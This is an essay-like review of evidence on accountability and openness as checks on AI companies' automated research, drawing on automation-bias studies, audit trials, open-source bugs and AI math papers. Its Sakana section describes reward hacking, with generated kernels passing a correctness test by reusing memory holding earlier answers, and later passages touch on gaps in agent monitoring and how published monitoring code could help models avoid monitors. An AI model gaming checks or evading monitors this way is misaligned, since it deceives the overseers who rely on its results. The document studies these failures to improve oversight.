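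The best evidence is one randomised trial of accountability, though in an industry very different from AI development. The evidence for openness comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons and individual cases.

### People who answer for a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights with 100 events that needed a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

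The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these, while students without one missed 3%. For six other events, the aid gave bad advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89.

These students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. So a lab can't assume that staff who know agents make mistakes will check for them.

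In 1996, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues reported two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, on the effects of accountability. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite this work in support of their comprehension audits. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues similarly found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

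However, feeling accountable is different from being held accountable. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a clearer effect in a 2000 study of students, in which making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Professional pilots may already feel accountable for their flights, so an experimenter could add little. If so, formal accountability should help most where staff don't currently feel responsible for an agent's mistakes.

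The effect of accountability probably also depends on what people have to answer for. If a lab judges its researchers only on how many experiments they finish, it penalises careful checking, which lowers that number. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded from a 1999 review that accountability improves judgement mainly when people know before they decide that they will have to explain how they reached the decision to someone whose views they don't know. When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. Having to justify the data filter to a manager eager to start the next training run doesn't encourage a researcher to doubt it.

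Adding a second person may help less than a lab hopes. In another experiment by Skitka's group, two-person crews missed as many unannounced events as people working alone, and followed as much bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. The twelve-person lab, which requires two people to approve a large run, should therefore have each record a judgement before hearing the other's.

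These experiments are fairly good evidence that accountability for accuracy can increase checking on a short, simple task. But the students could check the aid by glancing at a dial. Checking an agent's experiment may take a day, and a researcher who has ten minutes can't do it, however accountable they feel. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the problem as one of users, technical design and organisations, and holding individuals accountable addresses only the users.

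There is little comparable evidence with current AI. In a more recent experiment with an AI-based decision aid, people checked more when they were told about the system's errors, but not when they were told that they were responsible. A preregistered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing whether accountability for an AI tool's errors changes how much people rely on its forecasts. It runs until December 2027.

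### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence about accountability comes from a two-year trial with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, but each chose and paid its own auditor.

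The rules already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off any who filed false reports. Even so, 29% of audits in the ordinary system falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them.

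The trial covered 473 plants and randomly assigned half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

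False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

Repeating only a fifth of the readings was enough to make lying risky. If an auditor falsified ten readings, the chance that the agency would repeat at least one was

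1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

A similar arrangement could work for some audits of AI companies. If an evaluator reads 45 unreviewed code changes and reports two serious faults, a second evaluator could reread nine of the changes, chosen at random. The companies or a government could pay both evaluators through a common fund.

The size of the benefit is harder to estimate. The trial tested the four changes together, so the effect of each one alone is unknown. METR takes no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but each company still chooses its evaluators and controls their access. There are also so few qualified evaluators that assigning them at random would do less to make them independent of the companies than it did in the trial, which involved hundreds of plants.

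Pollution also has a true level that a second visit can measure, at least approximately. An evaluator's conclusion that the risk from automated research is low is a judgement, so a second evaluator's disagreement does not show that the first was dishonest.

The plants presumably cut their pollution because more accurate reports would reach a regulator that could close them or cut off their water and electricity. The regulator already penalised plants surprisingly often when it had evidence of violations. Few outside bodies have comparable power over an AI company's internal research. More honest audits would still give the public more information, but a company might not respond to them as the plants did.

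### Open code with few readers

Open-source software should be a good test of openness, since anyone can read the code. In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond expressed the hope that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Two well-known failures show that finding bugs depends heavily on whether anyone actually reads the code.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The program did not check whether a request asked for more data than it should receive, so an attacker could read a server's private memory, including passwords and encryption keys. A developer had reviewed the change before it was added. The flawed version came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the bug in April 2014, after a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found it. During those two years anyone could have read the faulty code,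 but OpenSSL had very little money and only a handful of regular developers.

Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to xz, a free compression tool, and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 a new release contained a deliberately hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and published his findings in late March, before the release had reached most servers.

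Openness helped here because Freund could read the code and trace the delay to its source. It had also helped the attacker, who gained trust through the project's open way of working. Part of the attack was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, so someone who had read only the repository would have missed that part. An evaluator who reads an AI company's training code likewise needs to confirm that the company ran that version.

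We can't tell from either case whether closed software would have done better, because outsiders find it harder to learn how long its bugs last. In a larger study in 2006, Ozment and Schechter examined seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for careful security reviews. Developers found fewer of the vulnerabilities present at the start of that period as time went on, which suggests that the code was getting safer. Even so, the median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years.

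The evidence about repair is better. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues compared how quickly software companies fixed security flaws before and after the flaws became public. They reported in 2010 that disclosure made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment, and that open-source projects released fixes faster than companies with closed code. The comparison was not randomised, and serious flaws may be more likely to become public and more urgent to fix. But the effect is large, and it makes sense because a public flaw puts the company's customers at risk and its managers under pressure to explain it.

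AI companies' code changes faster than that of open-source projects, and much of it would be useless to an outsider without the data and chips to run it, which makes outside review harder. But AI can now review code that no volunteer would bother to read, which eases the shortage of reviewers. AI also makes it easier for attackers to search public code.

### Sharing research materials

Scientists can publish their code and data so that others can repeat the analysis. The journal *Management Science* began to require this in 2019, and Fišar and colleagues organised more than 700 reviewers to test nearly 500 of its articles. Before the rule, only 12% of articles came with such materials, and reviewers could largely reproduce the results of 55% of those. Under the rule, they could largely reproduce the results of 68% of all articles. Most of the remaining failures involved data that reviewers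 could not obtain, since they could largely reproduce the results of more than 95% of articles when they had the necessary data and equipment.

Other studies suggest that sharing data and code is not enough to make results reproducible. Hardwicke and colleagues tried to reproduce results from 35 psychology articles whose data were available and usable. They succeeded with 11 on their own and another 11 with help from the original researchers, but in the other 13 at least one number still did not match. None of the mismatches clearly threatened an article's main conclusion. In a 2022 study, Trisovic and colleagues ran more than 9,000 files of shared research code, and 74% stopped with an error on the first attempt.

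This is fairly strong evidence that requiring researchers to share their materials makes results easier to reproduce, particularly if someone checks that the materials work. It is weaker evidence that the results are true, because rerunning an analysis repeats its mistakes. In the filter project, sharing the logs would help if a reader noticed from them that one run had restarted.

Open publication can also speed up correction. A study of COVID-19 research reported by Science Chronicle (2025) found that preprints, which are posted before peer review, took a median of 29 days to retract, while journal articles took 139. Both were free to read, so access does not explain the difference. Preprints may be retracted faster because readers can comment on them immediately, but also because withdrawing them involves fewer formalities. The comparison leaves out flawed papers that nobody retracted.

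### The speed-ups that came from the test

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system wrote kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that many of them ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions, and it published the kernels along with its paper.

Within about a day, people on social media had run some of the kernels and found that the gains were not real. One that Sakana had listed as far faster than the standard version was about three times slower. A flaw in the test let some kernels pass by reusing memory that still held the correct answer from an earlier calculation, rather than computing it. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way around the correctness check, apologised, and revised its paper and its tests.

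This was reward hacking, and outsiders corrected it faster than almost any internal review would have. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because a hundredfold speed-up is suspicious, the code was public, and anyone with a suitable chip could run it in minutes. A gain of 2% would have attracted less attention, and few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run.

The case is also a well-known success for openness, and nobody knows how many published results from automated research contain a similar flaw that no outsider has looked for. Publication exposed the problem, but an engineer at Sakana could have found it before the announcement by rerunning the fastest kernels with a different test. A frontier lab could get much of the same benefit without publishing by giving the code to people who have no stake in the result and want to prove it wrong.

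### Three papers out of 722

The largest public test of automated research so far is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. The company warned that some results without machine-checked proofs might contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI explained the fault in each withdrawn paper and keeps a public log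 of the changes.

Openness and accountability worked together here, because readers could inspect the papers and the company had accepted that it must answer for them. When outsiders criticised earlier OpenAI papers in August, a spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for their correctness (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). The three withdrawals are only 0.4% of the total, but this is a minimum error rate after one day of reading.

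About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is very weak statistical evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because if Lean made no difference, three papers chosen at random would all lack it about 17% of the time (0.55^3 ≈ 0.17). Since all three failed because of the same error, it may be fairer to count them as one case, which raises the figure to 55%. The better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects a proof with an invalid step, however fluent the accompanying text.

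A checked proof supports only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, gives an example. Fermat's last theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless version that allowed zero would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept that statement as properly written, though nobody could prove it. The greater danger is a statement that is provable but weaker than the one in the paper.

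Xena counts about 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary rather than the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. Something similar happened in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether a space shaped like a four-dimensional sphere must also have the sphere's usual smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers say that infinitely many exist.

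Even when a proof is published, it can be hard to check. Reading the theorem's statement can take a lot of work. In Lean, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Running the code can be hard too. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's last theorem was 13 million lines long, and the blog's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

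Mathematics is close to the best case for this kind of openness because readers can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers objected to the model being closed, but outsiders could still test OpenAI's results. OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so readers know roughly how many attempts lay behind the successes. By contrast, readers of a paper about a better data filter have to trust a training run that they cannot repeat.

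Still, a lab can use the method for parts of its work. For instance, software could check every restarted run against the written specification. As with Lean, someone has to confirm that the specification captures what the lab cares about, and no specification would be enough to prove that a model is safe to deploy.

Catching some errors also takes a reader with knowledge that the company lacks and a proof checker cannot supply. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that the model had found existing papers, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged, and that the vice president deleted the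 post. Checking the proofs would not have revealed the mistake, because the mathematics was sound and the error was in crediting it to GPT-5.

Outside tests of the systems that oversee AI companies' research provide more direct evidence. In 2026, outside testing found gaps in OpenAI's agent monitoring, and the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is the closest case to what overseers care about, because it involves a frontier lab's own controls and the faults led to a change. But it is only one case, and OpenAI had agreed to the testing, so it is weak evidence of how a less willing company would respond.

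### When nobody looks, or the wrong people do

Openness depends on outsiders being willing to examine what is published. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians responded to OpenAI's release of more than 700 papers at once by saying that nobody had asked for the work. The group called the release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with the company. Chen writes that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. An expert may need days to check one, usually for no pay. If AI companies publish far more than people want to read, most of their work will go unexamined even though it is public.

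Most people ignore routine disclosures even when reading them would take only a few minutes. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked software shoppers online and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. In Gujarat, the regulator's staff treated the old audit reports mostly as a formality because they thought the readings were unreliable, which gave auditors even less reason to measure anything. Quarterly reports on internal AI risk could also become a formality if the officials who receive them never ask questions or request the underlying data.

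Certificates can create a similar routine. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an audit under this standard checks whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building. A lab could therefore pass even if nobody had ever used its well-documented approval process to refuse anything. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that human oversight could become "a procedural checkpoint", and recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it.

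Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people behave worse. In experiments that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, advisers had an incentive to mislead the people they advised. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more biased advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Recipients discounted the advice, but not by enough. These were short experiments with strangers, whereas professional evaluators have reputations to protect. Even so, the results suggest that an evaluator who depends on a company for access should try to reduce that dependence as well as disclose it.

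Publication can also help attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang recorded attacks on computers that researchers had set up as bait, and reported in 2006 that fixing a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks. Attackers could use the fix to find the flaw, and many users had not yet installed it. Organisations may also reveal more than they intended. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to a finding that most papers on a large preprint site contain information that nobody meant to share, including passwords. An AI company that published its monitoring code could similarly show an intruder how to avoid the monitors, and could show its own models too if the code ended up in their training data.

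Security researchers have a partial solution. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tells the maker first and normally publishes after 90 days, whether or not a fix is ready. The maker gets time to protect its users but can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Evaluators could agree on a similar deadline with AI companies before starting work, so that neither side has to negotiate one after an embarrassing finding. They would need to adapt it because faults in trained models may take months of retraining to remove. One option is to announce promptly that a serious fault exists and which models it affects, but withhold details that would help someone exploit it until the company has repaired or withdrawn those models.
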